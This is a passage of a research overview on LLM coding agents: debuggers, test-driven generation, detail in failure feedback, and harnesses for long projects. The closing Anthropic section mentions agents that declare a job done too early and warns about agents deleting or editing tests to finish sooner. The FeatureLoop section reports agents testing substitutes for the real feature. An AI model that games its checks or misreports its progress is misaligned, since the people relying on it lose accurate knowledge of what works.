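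Daxerer and colleagues ran their own experiment in October 2026. They put one-line faults into 144 short Python programs, for example by changing a minus sign to a plus, and asked agents to name the faulty line. They also rewrote the programs in ways that kept their behaviour the same, such as renaming variables or restructuring loops, so that the models could rely less on remembered text. The agents worked without tools, with an optional debugger and a way to run scripts, or with the same tools and an instruction to use them. These are the shares of faults that they located in the rewritten programs:

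| Model | No tools | Optional tools | Instruction to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The instruction removed about 60% of the remaining errors made by the two weaker models, but it multiplied the number of tokens by 15 to 27. When tools were optional, the agents used the debugger in at most 6% of runs. Sol and Qwen nearly always ran a short script to see what the program returned, and Luna usually answered without using any tool.

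Many of the errors that models made without tools came from code that looked suspicious but worked. Some rewritten programs contained conditions with a double negation, such as "if it is not the case that x is not positive". Luna and Qwen wrongly blamed one of these conditions in about 70% of their new errors on those programs. Running the program shows that the condition behaves correctly, which probably explains why tools helped most on those programs.

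The original programs were short, with a median of 8 to 19 lines, depending on difficulty. The agents also had a precise description of the correct behaviour and knew that there was exactly one fault. Someone with a large new program often has none of these advantages, so these results don't show that current models can find faults in any program just by reading it.

Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, used real projects instead. They gave agents 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, with tests that reproduced each bug. Some agents had a shell, where they could run any command and add print statements. Others had a debugger and only limited ways to run Python. A third group had both. The researchers ran every combination three times.

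| Model | Shell | Debugger | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 56.7% | 49.6% | 58.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 40.3% | 57.9% |

Agents repaired a smaller share of bugs when a debugger replaced the shell, and almost the same share when they had both. Shell agents and debugger agents also didn't specialise in different bugs. For Nemotron, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeded was 62.7% with two shell agents and 60.3% with one of each. In an earlier trial that ran each tool only once, Nemotron did slightly better with the debugger, 57.0% to 55.6%. Many earlier comparisons of debugging tools also rest on single runs, so small differences in them may be due to chance.

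In early runs by Magnuson and colleagues, the debugger agents often edited a file without inspecting any values in the running program, ran the tests, and edited again until they ran out of turns. The researchers therefore locked the editing tool until the agent had used the debugger successfully at least once. Neither of the two models is among the strongest available, and both may have been trained much more on using shells than on using debuggers. Debug2Fix, another 2026 system, got better results by giving the debugger to a separate agent that specialised in it.

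So current agents seem to get most of what a debugger would provide by running the code and printing values. There is less evidence about logs and assertions that stay in a program. None of these experiments tested whether they help a person or an agent find a silent fault faster in a large program that a model has just written. The support for adding them comes from examples such as the missing column, the results for data analysis, and long experience with programs written by people.

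Tests can also narrow the search when a bug report describes a symptom but not its location in the code. *IssueExec* (2026) starts from the report, finds tests for the same behaviour, and records which code they run. The code that needs to change is usually in that record, which is much smaller than the whole project. The record also includes general code that almost every test runs, so the system has to filter that out. In their survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) class this as using tests for analysis, separate from using them to write or repair code. The method depends on having tests for individual features, which a project built feature by feature already has and a program written in one go often lacks.

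## Is it the small steps or the tests that help?

To find out whether small steps or tests reduce mistakes, researchers have to change one and leave the other alone. The most direct evidence comes from *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, February 2026), in which eight models wrote the same 100 Python classes in four ways.

### Four ways to write a class

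A class is a group of functions, or methods, that share stored data. One of the 100 tasks is a vending machine, and this invented class is a simplified version of it:

```python
class VendingMachine:
    def __init__(self):
        self.balance = 0
        self.items = {}

    def insert_coin(self, amount):
        self.balance += amount

    def restock_item(self, name, quantity):
        self.items[name]["quantity"] += quantity

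    def add_item(self, name, price, quantity):
        if name in self.items:
            self.restock_item(name, quantity)
        else:
            self.items[name] = {"price": price, "quantity": quantity}

    def purchase_item(self, name):
        item = self.items[name]
        if item["quantity"] > 0 and self.balance >= item["price"]:
            self.balance -= item["price"]
            item["quantity"] -= 1
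```

The 100 classes contain 412 methods. For each class, the model received a skeleton that described every method and, where the class needed one, included a finished `__init__`, which sets up the stored data.

In the simplest procedure, the model wrote the whole class in one go. In two others, it wrote one method at a time, either with its earlier methods in view or from the skeleton alone. In the test-driven procedure, the model also wrote one method at a time, but it first worked out which methods depend on others and chose an order. Before writing each method, it received a set of tests, usually four. If the code failed any of them, the model diagnosed the failure and tried again, up to three times.

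A class counted as correct only if all its methods passed a separate set of hidden tests.

| Model | Whole class | Method by method | Each method separately | Method by method with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v3 | 47% | 46% | 31% | 68% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 45% | 29% | 20% | 71% |
| qwen2.5-coder-7B | 33% | 16% | 28% | 46% |
| qwen2.5-coder-32B | 43% | 33% | 31% | 63% |
| qwen3-coder-30B | 44% | 50% | 33% | 65% |
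| qwen3-coder-480B | 55% | 53% | 46% | 68% |
| qwen3-235B | 49% | 48% | 42% | 70% |
| gemini3-flash | 57% | 59% | 46% | 71% |

All eight models are weaker than the best ones of December 2026, so the differences between columns matter more than the scores themselves.

### Small steps without tests

Small steps alone gave no consistent gain. On average, the models did five points worse when they wrote a class method by method than when they wrote it all at once. Only qwen3-coder-30B and gemini3-flash did better, by six and two points, and with 100 classes, gains of that size could easily be chance.

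Two models, gpt-oss-120B and qwen2.5-coder-7B, account for most of that loss. Without them, the average loss is one point. When gpt-oss-120B worked method by method, about 40% of its methods failed all their hidden tests, compared with 13% when it wrote the whole class. Small mistakes would usually leave some tests passing, so much of this code probably didn't run at all, though the researchers don't explain why.

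The two procedures give similar results, probably because a model that writes a whole class in one go also writes its methods one after another, with the earlier ones in its context. Splitting the work into separate requests changes little unless something happens between them, such as a test.

Every model did worse when it wrote each method separately than when it wrote the whole class. Without seeing `add_item`, a model might write a `purchase_item` that looks up the quantity under `"stock"`, a name `add_item` doesn't use. Each method would look sensible on its own, but every purchase would crash.

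The quality of the task descriptions and tests sometimes mattered more than step size. The classes come from an older benchmark, ClassEval, in which some descriptions left out important conditions, some tests called the wrong method, and others depended on files or the current time. Liang and colleagues fixed these faults, wrote the visible tests, and named the new version ClassEval-TDD. The fixes raised gemini3-flash's score for whole classes from 25% to 57%, a larger gain than any model got from the test-driven procedure. They also cut the average disadvantage of writing one method at a time from 9.8 points to 4.9. Part of the improvement probably comes from fairer grading, since a faulty test can reject correct code.

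### What the tests added

With tests, the share of correct classes rose by 12 to 26 percentage points over each model's best result without them. The gain was 12 to 42 points over the untested method-by-method procedure, which is the closer comparison.

Tests can help before anyone runs them, because they add detail to the task description. A test might show that adding five colas twice leaves ten in the machine, which a short description of `add_item` might not make clear. If the code gets this wrong, the test fails when it is run, and the model can use that failure to fix the code.

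The number of repairs suggests that much of the gain came from the added description. Only 15 of gpt-oss-120B's 412 methods, fewer than 4%, failed the visible tests at the first attempt and needed repair. Yet 91% of its methods passed the hidden tests, compared with 73% when it wrote whole classes without tests. Even if every repair had succeeded and also fixed another method that relied on the repaired one, repairs would explain less than half of the difference. For six of the eight models, the gain in correct methods was larger than the share of methods that needed repair. The clearest exception is qwen2.5-coder-7B, which had to repair 98 methods, enough to account for its whole gain.

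The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the researchers tested the effect of removing only one part of the procedure, the diagnosis step. Without it, the models repaired their code directly from the error messages, and the share of correct classes changed by between −4 and +2 points, so diagnosing the error first made little difference. The experiment didn't separate the effect of seeing the tests beforehand from the effect of running them. Only the test-driven procedure had the model plan the order of the methods, and the researchers didn't measure the effect of that plan either.

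The most important missing condition is one in which the model writes a whole class in one go, with the same tests and repairs. Liang and colleagues attribute the gains to "test-driven incremental synthesis itself". Their results support the "test-driven" part, but without that condition we can't tell whether working incrementally contributed anything.

In their survey of test-driven methods, Liang and colleagues warn that comparing code generation with and without tests can mix the effects of extra specification, extra computation, choosing among several candidates, and repair. Extra computation is an unlikely explanation here, at least for the stronger models, because the untested method-by-method procedure also used a separate request for each method, and the stronger models averaged at most 0.15 repairs per method. The test-driven procedure didn't choose among candidates either.

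Someone starting a new program rarely has tests as good as these. The researchers wrote them by hand, and for half the classes the tests ran at least 99% of the lines in the correct solution.

### Correct methods in incorrect classes

With tests, five models got more than 90% of their methods right, but no model got more than 71% of the classes right, leaving a composition gap between methods and whole classes.

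Compounding explains much of the gap. The classes have about four methods each, and 91% accuracy per method would make about 68% of classes fully correct even if the methods never interacted. gpt-oss-120B reached 71%, so the size of the gap is no evidence that the methods fitted together badly.

Better evidence comes from the 55 classes in which at least one method depends on another. Every model got a smaller share of these right than of the other 45, by 8 to 16 percentage points. But all the models wrote the same classes, so they may all have done worse on the 55 because those classes are harder for other reasons, such as having more methods.

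Dependencies also affect the order in which a model should write and test the methods. In the vending machine, `add_item` calls `restock_item` if the item is already there. If the model writes `add_item` first, a test that adds cola twice will fail because `restock_item` doesn't exist yet. The model may then use its three repairs on code that was correct. To avoid this, it can write each method only after the ones it depends on.

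All eight models wrote `add_item` first. They seem to have followed the everyday order, in which people add a product to a machine before they restock it, instead of the order the code required. For a music player, all eight wrote `remove_song` before `stop`, although removing a song depends on being able to stop it.

The order was wrong in only 3 to 11 of the 100 classes, depending on the model. The models more often listed dependencies that didn't exist, which does little harm beyond delaying a method. An ordinary program could check a proposed order against the model's list of dependencies, but the researchers deliberately left the orders unchanged.

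### Tests as a description of the task

The idea that tests help a model understand a task is older than ClassEval-TDD. *Test-Driven Development and LLM-based Code Generation* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) added test cases to problems from HumanEval and MBPP and found that models consistently solved more of the problems. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) used tests to find out what a user wanted by letting the user accept or reject examples of the program's behaviour. *Tests as Prompt* (2025) evaluated 18 models with tests as the specification and concluded that the models mainly needed to get better at following instructions and learning from the prompt.

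*Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, July 2026) measured the effect of showing models tests without running any. Several of the researchers had also worked on ClassEval-TDD. They gave five open models a problem description, usually with up to three tests. Each model wrote one program, with no chance to repair it, and the researchers graded the program on inputs the model hadn't seen.

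On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with stricter grading, the tests raised the share of correct programs by 7 to 10 percentage points. Showing the same inputs without the expected outputs raised it by only 2 to 4 points, so most of the benefit came from the outputs. On recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, the tests gave no reliable gain. The hard part of a contest problem is usually finding a method that works, and a few examples of correct output don't provide one.

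A test is most useful to a model when it settles a question that the description leaves open. One task asked for a function that removes duplicates from a list. For the input `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, one version of the test expected `[3, 1, 2]`, in the original order, and another expected `[1, 2, 3]`, in sorted order. The researchers wrote 120 such pairs of tests and checked whether a model wrote the right program for both. The best model, Qwen3.8-27B, did so for 66% of the pairs. When the researchers stated each rule in words, the same model succeeded every time. None of the five models has more than 27 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 models had their written reasoning turned off, so stronger models may infer rules from tests more reliably. Still, it helps to put a known rule in the description as well as in a test.

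Tests that catch more mistakes don't necessarily describe the task better. For 180 tasks, the researchers compared sets of three tests that caught 92% of faulty programs with sets of three that caught 62%. No model's share of correct programs rose or fell by more than about one percentage point when it saw the stronger tests instead of the weaker ones. The strength of a test suite therefore seems to make little difference unless the tests are run.

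The content of the tests also matters during repair. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) used the same repair process throughout and changed only the instructions for writing tests. One set of instructions included the full specification, divided into rules, and required one test per rule. Another included only a short request for the program and advice to test invalid inputs and unusual cases. When the researchers separated these changes, they found that the difference in results came from the specification's content, not from dividing it into rules or requiring a test for each.

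### Does it help if the model writes the tests first?

A model that writes its own tests gets no new information about what the user wants, but writing them may help it consider unusual inputs before it commits to a solution. Yu, Li and colleagues measured this in *TDD-Agent* (August 2026).

One experiment used 224 LiveCodeBench problems and a prompt that asked the model to write tests before the code, without running either. Adding the request for tests to the prompt raised GPT-5-mini's score from 68.4% to 70.0%, DeepSeek-V3.2's from 67.3% to 67.9%, and Qwen3-Coder-30B's from 43.8% to 44.9%. Reasoning of any kind mattered much more for two of the models. Asking for reasoning in words before the code raised GPT-5-mini from 53% to 67% and DeepSeek from 45% to 67%. Many current models reason this way without a special prompt.

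Yu and colleagues then tested a full agent on 455 functions missing from eight Python projects. The agent wrote tests for a function, wrote the function, and ran the tests, for up to ten rounds. After each round it could change both the code and the tests. The researchers compared this with simpler versions:

| Procedure | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 68.4% | 73.6% | 53.0% |
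| Tests first, then code, no revision | 69.9% | 76.5% | 54.5% |
| Code, then self-review without tests | 72.1% | 81.5% | 54.1% |
| Tests first, then revision of the code only | 70.1% | 79.6% | 57.4% |
| Tests first, then revision of code and tests | 78.2% | 90.8% | 59.3% |

Writing tests first without revision added only 1.5 to 2.9 points. When they could revise the code but not the tests, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek did slightly worse than when they reviewed their code without tests, probably because some tests were wrong. The full procedure gained 6 to 17 points over writing code alone. Each task was a single function, so the gain can't come from dividing a program into small steps. Some of it may come from the extra rounds.

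Telling an agent to follow test-driven development has had little measurable effect so far. The survey by Liang and colleagues describes a trial in which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved three of 14 tasks without such instructions and four with them, but used 78% more tokens with them. With different test-driven instructions, written for the Java framework Spring Boot, it solved seven of ten tasks, compared with eight without them. In a trial with 100 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 31 with or without the instructions. These trials measured whether the agents solved the tasks, and the agents may have read the instructions without following them.

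An agent that runs its code may not change anything as a result. In the bug-repair experiments of *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), commercial agents that could run code without restriction edited their code after running it in only 49% of cases. Claude Code did so in 68% and Codex in 31%. Some results contain little information an agent can use, such as a bare message that all tests passed or an error caused by the computer's setup.

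### Testing a program after writing all of it

ClassEval-TDD had no procedure in which a model wrote all the code before testing any of it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this with larger programs in *RepoZero*. Their agents had to reproduce the behaviour of Python libraries in JavaScript, or of C and C++ libraries in Rust. Each agent received a description of the functions and four examples with correct outputs. A task counted as solved only if every output in the hidden tests matched the original library's.

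For the JavaScript tasks, the researchers added a loop of testing and correction. One agent wrote the entire program. A testing agent then made up new inputs and ran the original library to get the correct outputs. If the new program gave different outputs, the errors went back to the first agent, which revised its code. With DeepSeek V3.1, the loop solved these shares of the tasks:

| Harness | No extra testing | One round | Two rounds |
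|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 26% | 36% | 43% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 44% | 46% | 52% |

The program was complete before the testing agent wrote its first test, so testing helped even without small steps. But the two extra rounds also gave the agent more time, and the researchers didn't compare them with the same amount of extra work without tests. In LongCLI-Bench, test feedback helped more than repeated attempts, so time alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The choice of harness mattered about as much as the testing, since OpenHands scored slightly lower after two rounds of testing than mini-SWE-agent did with none.

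In the first column, both harnesses let the model run commands while it worked, so neither was limited to one-shot generation. Zhang and colleagues observed that most of the stronger agents wrote and ran their own tests without being told to. The loop added tests with reliable answers, which was possible only because the original library existed. For a program with no existing version, somebody has to decide what the correct outputs are.

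None of these experiments compares testing after every step with testing at the end while keeping the model, tests and amount of computation the same. The case for testing early therefore rests mainly on the argument that mistakes are easier to find in a small change.

The best model in *RepoZero*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved at most 55% of the JavaScript tasks. The newer *Zero2Repo* benchmark (Yang, Shi and colleagues, September 2026) has different tasks, so its results aren't directly comparable. In *Zero2Repo*, agents start with a requirements document, a description of the program's interface and an empty folder. They must pass all the acceptance tests, which they can't see before they submit. On one task, every combination of model and harness failed.

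Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) measured how much each kind of check helps on much shorter programs. Their system, *LLMLOOP*, checks a finished Java program in several stages and sends what it finds back to the model, GPT-4o-mini. On 164 problems translated from HumanEval, the model solved 71.7% without any checks. Fixing code that didn't compile raised this to 76.4%, and running the example tests supplied with the problems raised it to 79.5%. Checking for poor coding habits, such as unused variables, made almost no difference. Tests the model wrote itself added about one percentage point.

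The order of the stages affects these figures, because each stage can fix only what the earlier ones missed. The model's own tests might have added more if they had come first. Tests generated by a tool called EvoSuite would have been of little use at any stage, because they record what the code already does, so a program that gives the wrong answer passes them. They can only reveal later changes in behaviour.

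## What must a model be told when a test fails?

An agent may learn from a failed test only that something is wrong, or it may also learn which input caused the failure, what the program returned and what it should have returned. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this difference matters over a long series of changes to one program.

### A hundred rounds of changes

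In StaminaBench, an agent first builds a small web server from a written specification, then receives 100 rounds of change requests, each with five changes. The server stores records and answers requests over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. In one scenario, the records describe batches of coffee and customers' subscriptions. One round added a grind preference to each subscription, renamed the field for a batch's weight, allowed longer country names, added an optional shipment date, and added a web address that returns the number of batches. In long runs, the programs grew to about 6,000 lines.

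After each round, the benchmark's software generates tests for everything the server should do at that point and runs them over HTTP. It derives the tests from a structured description of the server without using a language model, which should make them more reliable than tests written by a model. The agent never sees the tests. If a test still fails after the allowed retries, the run ends. The score is the number of rounds completed, including the initial build, so the maximum is 101.

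Sobal and colleagues ran seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, in six harnesses. Each combination they tried worked through the same 20 scenarios. Without retries, the best combination, GLM-5 in the Mini-SWE harness, completed an average of only 6.2 rounds.

### Three kinds of message

When the researchers allowed retries, they varied what the agent learned about the failure:

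| Level of detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Minimal | "One or more issues were detected, no further information is available." |
| Medium | "2/171 tests failed", with the tests' names, such as `test_coffeeproduction_supplier_deletion_sets_null` |
| Detailed | "POST /coffeebatch returned 201, expected 400 or 422", with the name of the field and the data sent |

A POST request creates a record. The code 201 means the server created it, while 400 and 422 mean it rejected the data. In the detailed example, the test sent a record for a batch of coffee with the roast level set to null, an explicit empty value. The specification doesn't allow null there, but the server stored the record anyway.

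This invented function contains such a mistake:

```python
def read_roast_level(record):
    level = record.get("roast_level")
    if level is None:
        return "medium"
    return level
```

If a request leaves out the roast level, the server should use the default, "medium". If the request contains null, the server should reject it. But `record.get` returns `None` in both cases, so the function treats them the same way. The repair separates them:

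```python
def read_roast_level(record):
    if "roast_level" not in record:
        return "medium"
    if record["roast_level"] is None:
        raise ValueError("roast_level cannot be null")
    return record["roast_level"]
```

An agent that gets the detailed message can go straight to this function, but one that gets the minimal message has to recheck the whole server, and the faulty function looks reasonable.

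### How much came from retrying, and how much from information?

GLM-5 in the OpenCode harness shows the difference most clearly:

| Feedback | Retries allowed per round | Average rounds completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.5 |
| Minimal | 2 | 10.7 |
| Detailed | 2 | 57.0 |

Allowing two retries with almost no information more than doubled the number of rounds. Detailed messages with the same two retries multiplied that number by about five. Another model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 1.1 rounds without retries, 2.8 with two retries and minimal messages, and 39.4 with two retries and detailed messages. With minimal messages, every model averaged fewer than 11 rounds.

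The averages also give a rough estimate of how many failures the agent repaired. If every round has the same chance $q$ of ending the run, and there is no upper limit on the number of rounds, then

$$\text{average rounds completed} = \frac{1-q}{q}$$

Without feedback, the average of 4.5 rounds corresponds to an 18% chance of failure per round. The average of 10.7 with minimal messages corresponds to about 9%, and the average of 57.0 with detailed messages corresponds to about 1.2%, after allowing for the limit of 101 rounds. By this estimate, GLM-5 repaired about half of its failed rounds with minimal messages and about 93% with detailed ones. The true figures may differ, because later rounds involve a larger program and the runs without feedback rarely got that far.

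The detailed messages added little information about what the server should do, because every agent already had an instruction file with all the rules it needed to pass the tests without retries. The messages mainly showed which rule the agent had broken and where. In ClassEval-TDD, by contrast, much of the benefit of tests probably came from the detail they added to the task description.

Some of the advantage may have come from a reminder to validate incoming data rather than from the test results. In the published examples, only the detailed message ends with this reminder, and poor validation was one of the most common mistakes.

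### What the agents got wrong

Validation was often too loose, as in the roast-level example, or too strict. In one scenario, the specification described a pet's activity as ordinary text and its duration as a number from 0 to 480 minutes. Devstral Small 2 wrote code that accepted only four activities (walk, play, feed and groom) and durations from 1 to 120 minutes. Detailed feedback doesn't guarantee a repair, at least with a weak model. The test results included the server's error message, which listed both limits, but the agent kept the list of activities through all 11 attempts.

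In other failures, the agent applied a change too widely or not widely enough. When asked to rename `Subscription` to `MealPlan`, Kimi K2.5 also renamed the field `subscription_tier`, which should have kept its name. In a pottery scenario, it deleted a glaze recipe but left references to it in the records of firing sessions. The instruction file contained rules for both situations.

Sobal and colleagues suggest that agents attend less to instructions as the conversation grows, but they didn't test this by varying the conversation's length while keeping the task the same. Length also can't explain every case, because some agents broke the rules during the initial build, when the conversation had just begun. The instruction file stayed in the working folder, where agents could reread it, but this did not prevent every failure.

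### Harnesses, retries and programming languages

The harness mattered almost as much as the level of detail. With the same detailed messages, GLM-5 completed 57.0 rounds in OpenCode but only 15.1 in Mini-SWE. Qwen3.5-122B varied much less, completing 39.4 in OpenCode and 33.1 in Mini-SWE. Without feedback, GLM-5 had done slightly better in Mini-SWE, so a harness that suits a model on its first attempt may not suit it over many rounds of repair.

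Some runs ended because of the harness, not a mistake in the server's code. The OpenHands harness raises an error if an agent sends the same message four times in a row, and every later request fails. When the researchers allowed ten retries per round, this stopped 13 of GLM-5's 20 runs. Other agents tried to restart their server with a command that stops every process matching a piece of text. The command also matched the harness, so the agents shut themselves down. The instruction file had warned against this too.

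The stronger models' scores rose with more retries up to about five attempts per round, then levelled off. Weaker models gained much less. With ten retries, the agents solved many of the coding problems, and harness and tool failures made up a larger share of the remaining failures.

All seven models tended to do worse when writing the server in Rust instead of Python, and for four of them the difference was statistically significant. None did significantly better or worse in JavaScript. The researchers suspect that the training data contains fewer web servers in Rust. Rust's stricter compiler could also explain the difference, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

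### Repeated repair on short problems

The gains also level off early for short problems. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to five attempts at each problem in HumanEval and a cleaned-up version of MBPP. After a failed attempt, the model received the problem, its latest program and the error message. The table shows the percentage of the 257 MBPP problems that each of five models had solved by each stage.

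| Model | First attempt | One repair | Two repairs | Three repairs | Four repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.7 | 86.4 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.8 | 81.7 | 85.6 | 87.9 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8 | 86.8 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.5 | 85.2 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 |

Across both benchmarks, the first two repairs produced 76 to 95% of the total gain. The scores can't fall from one column to the next, because Arimbur stopped repairing each program as soon as it passed. The same tests supplied the error messages and the score, so some repairs may fit only those tests.

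The repair rate depended on the kind of error. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of name errors, where the message gives the undefined name, and about 66% of syntax errors. When the program ran but returned a wrong answer, they repaired only about 45%. A wrong answer doesn't identify the faulty step, but logs and traces can help locate it.

How a model used the message also mattered. In a separate trial with two repairs, Llama 3.3 70B gained 12.2 points on HumanEval when Arimbur told it to work out the cause of the error before fixing it, and 6.7 points when he only asked for a corrected function. Its first-attempt scores differed by three points between these runs, although the initial prompt was the same, so part of the difference in gains may be chance. In ClassEval-TDD, a separate diagnosis step made little difference.

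Much of the gain on short problems may come from having more attempts. Arimbur also let four models make five independent attempts at each HumanEval problem, without error messages. Llama 3.3 70B solved 90.9% this way and 93.3% with repairs. Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% either way, and Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.9% with independent attempts and 76.8% with repairs. The independent attempts used more random sampling, so the comparison isn't exact. The two larger models did use less than half as many tokens when they repaired their code using error messages.

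Information about the failure probably mattered more in StaminaBench because the programs were much larger. A model has a fair chance of getting a ten-line function right when it rewrites it from scratch, but if it rewrites a server that has to pass more than 100 tests, it risks breaking the parts that already worked.

### When another attempt doesn't help

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) reports on longer series of repairs by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four sets of short problems in Python and Java. The first repair produced 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed. Whether a failed program recovered depended mostly on the problem. It was 36 times as likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first attempts at that problem had passed. Repair therefore worked mainly on problems the model could already solve some of the time.

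When the model received only a critique of its latest program, it repeated the same wrong program for ten attempts in about 38% of the unsuccessful series. When it also received the full history of earlier attempts, it did so in about 49%. The history didn't raise the recovery rate overall, and on competition problems it lowered the rate by 7.5 percentage points. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, in which a model's earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely.

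Other models changed their code each time without getting closer to a solution, which Arimbur calls thrashing. On one HumanEval problem, Llama 4 Maverick's program gave a wrong answer, then used an undefined name, then gave two more wrong answers, and finally timed out.

Models that reason before they answer may benefit from more attempts. According to *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving over successive rounds, while models that don't reason first levelled off early. Logic errors remained hard for both kinds to fix.

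### Better explanations and misleading ones

The quality of an explanation can matter as much as its length. In 2023, Olausson, Inala and colleagues replaced GPT-4's explanations of its own mistakes with ones written by a human programmer (*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*). The share of repaired programs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Evidently, GPT-4 could correct many of the programs once somebody had identified the problem. Models have improved a lot since then, so the size of this gap is probably out of date.

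*WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) compared kinds of feedback on web projects, each a series of 20 tasks. An agent had two attempts at each task and could not continue if both failed. After a failure, it received the test errors. The raw output could run to thousands of lines, so the researchers' software removed repeated messages and references to the testing tool's own code, then cut the rest to 3,000 characters. One retry with this feedback raised GLM-5's score from 25.0% to 44.5% of all tasks. Part of that gain came from later tasks that the agent could reach only because it had repaired an earlier one.

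The researchers then had a separate model write scripts that opened the application in a browser, clicked its buttons and recorded what appeared on the page. On the projects where these scripts ran, the weaker MiniMax M2.7 repaired 57.6% of its failed tasks when these observations were added to the test errors, compared with 45.1% with test errors alone. GLM-5's overall score fell from 44.5% to 37.7% when it received such observations, a drop within the normal variation between runs. But extra information can do harm. In the logs, some scripts examined the wrong address, and others recorded a real symptom but pointed to the wrong cause, which led GLM-5 to change working code.

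An earlier version, in which a model interpreted the browser's output before passing it on, did worse. For a calculator project, the model invented a page title and server errors. The number of tasks solved at the first attempt fell from 11 to 4 out of 20. The researchers then removed the interpretation step and passed on the recorded values directly.

People's comments also varied in usefulness. Two graduate students replaced the scripts on a few simple projects. One wrote specific observations, such as "the right bar is not stacked at the bottom", and the agent repaired 62% of the failures. The other often wrote vague comments, such as "I think it's fine", and the agent repaired 44%. With only two students, the difference may have other causes, but it is consistent with the results for detailed and minimal messages.

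### Failure reports for stronger models

The detailed messages in StaminaBench came from tests that were correct by design. New projects rarely have such tests, and a precise message from a wrong test would mislead the agent. Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that feedback this detailed is usually unavailable. Their results also cover only one kind of program, a web server with a clearly defined interface. They didn't run the strongest closed models because of the cost, which they estimated at $13,600 per configuration for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $22,700 for GPT-5.5.

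A later benchmark, FeatureLoop, tests stronger models on more varied software. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 61 tasks in existing projects and revealed the requirements in stages. In one condition, the agents also received failure reports and could make up to two corrections per stage. A report might state that an arrow connecting two shapes doesn't move when the user drags one of the shapes.

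Failure reports raised the average share of completed tasks from 51.6% to 64.1% and increased token use by 47%. Grok 4.6 rose from 37.7% to 63.9%, while GPT-6 Astra gained only two tasks, rising from 68.9% to 72.1%. Astra had fewer failures left to repair, but a small gain doesn't always mean that a model needs little help, since Hy3 also gained two tasks and still completed only 36.1%.

Only 15.4% of the failed stages became fully correct within two corrections, compared with a rough estimate of 93% for GLM-5 in StaminaBench. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that a report of a symptom may not reveal its cause. Among the tasks that no model completed, about a third of the final failures came from parts of the program that treated the same data inconsistently. An agent could correct one part without removing the inconsistency.

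The agents often missed this in their own checks. In 75.3% of the runs that ended in failure, the agent either didn't test the feature the way a user would reach it or tested a substitute, such as an internal function. In one case, a function for merging data passed the agent's test, but the running application still used the old code. A failure report is therefore more useful if it includes the exact steps that produce the fault, because the agent can repeat them after its repair.

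## How is a large program built feature by feature?

An agent that repairs one failure at a time still has to keep track of the whole project, and on a large program it can't do that from memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long project's files, commands and test results soon fill it. The harness can then replace the older text with a summary or start a new session. A new session has no memory of the previous one, so whatever the agent needs to know has to be in a file.

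Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a way to organise such files. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that even Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop over many sessions, could not build a good web application from a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai", the company's chat website. The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context partway through. In the next session, the agent found a half-built feature with no notes, guessed what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the basic application working again. Later in a project, an agent would see that some features existed and declare the job done.

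### A list, a script and a log

Anthropic's remedy uses a special prompt for the first session. The agent expands the user's request into a list of features, writes a script that starts the application, creates a progress file, and saves a first version in Git. Every later session uses the same model and tools, but with a prompt to build one feature.

The list for the copy of claude.ai has more than 200 entries, each describing something a user can do and the steps to check it. For example, one entry requires that the "New Chat" button start a new conversation and that the conversation appear in the sidebar. Each entry also has a `passes` field that starts as false. An agent that thinks the project is finished can see from the list how many entries are still marked false. The list also discourages the agent from writing the whole program in one go, because it works on only one entry per session.

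An agent could also finish early by shortening the list, so the prompt allows it to change only the `passes` field and strongly warns against deleting or editing tests. Anthropic chose JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to improperly overwrite a JSON file than a file of ordinary formatted text.

The agent starts each session by reading the progress file and the Git history, because it doesn't remember earlier sessions. It then runs the start script, so it doesn't have to work out again how to launch the application, and tries a basic task such as sending a chat message. If the last session left the application broken, the agent finds out before it adds anything. At the end of the session, it commits its changes to Git with a description and adds a summary to the progress file. If a change goes badly, the agent can return to the last version that worked.

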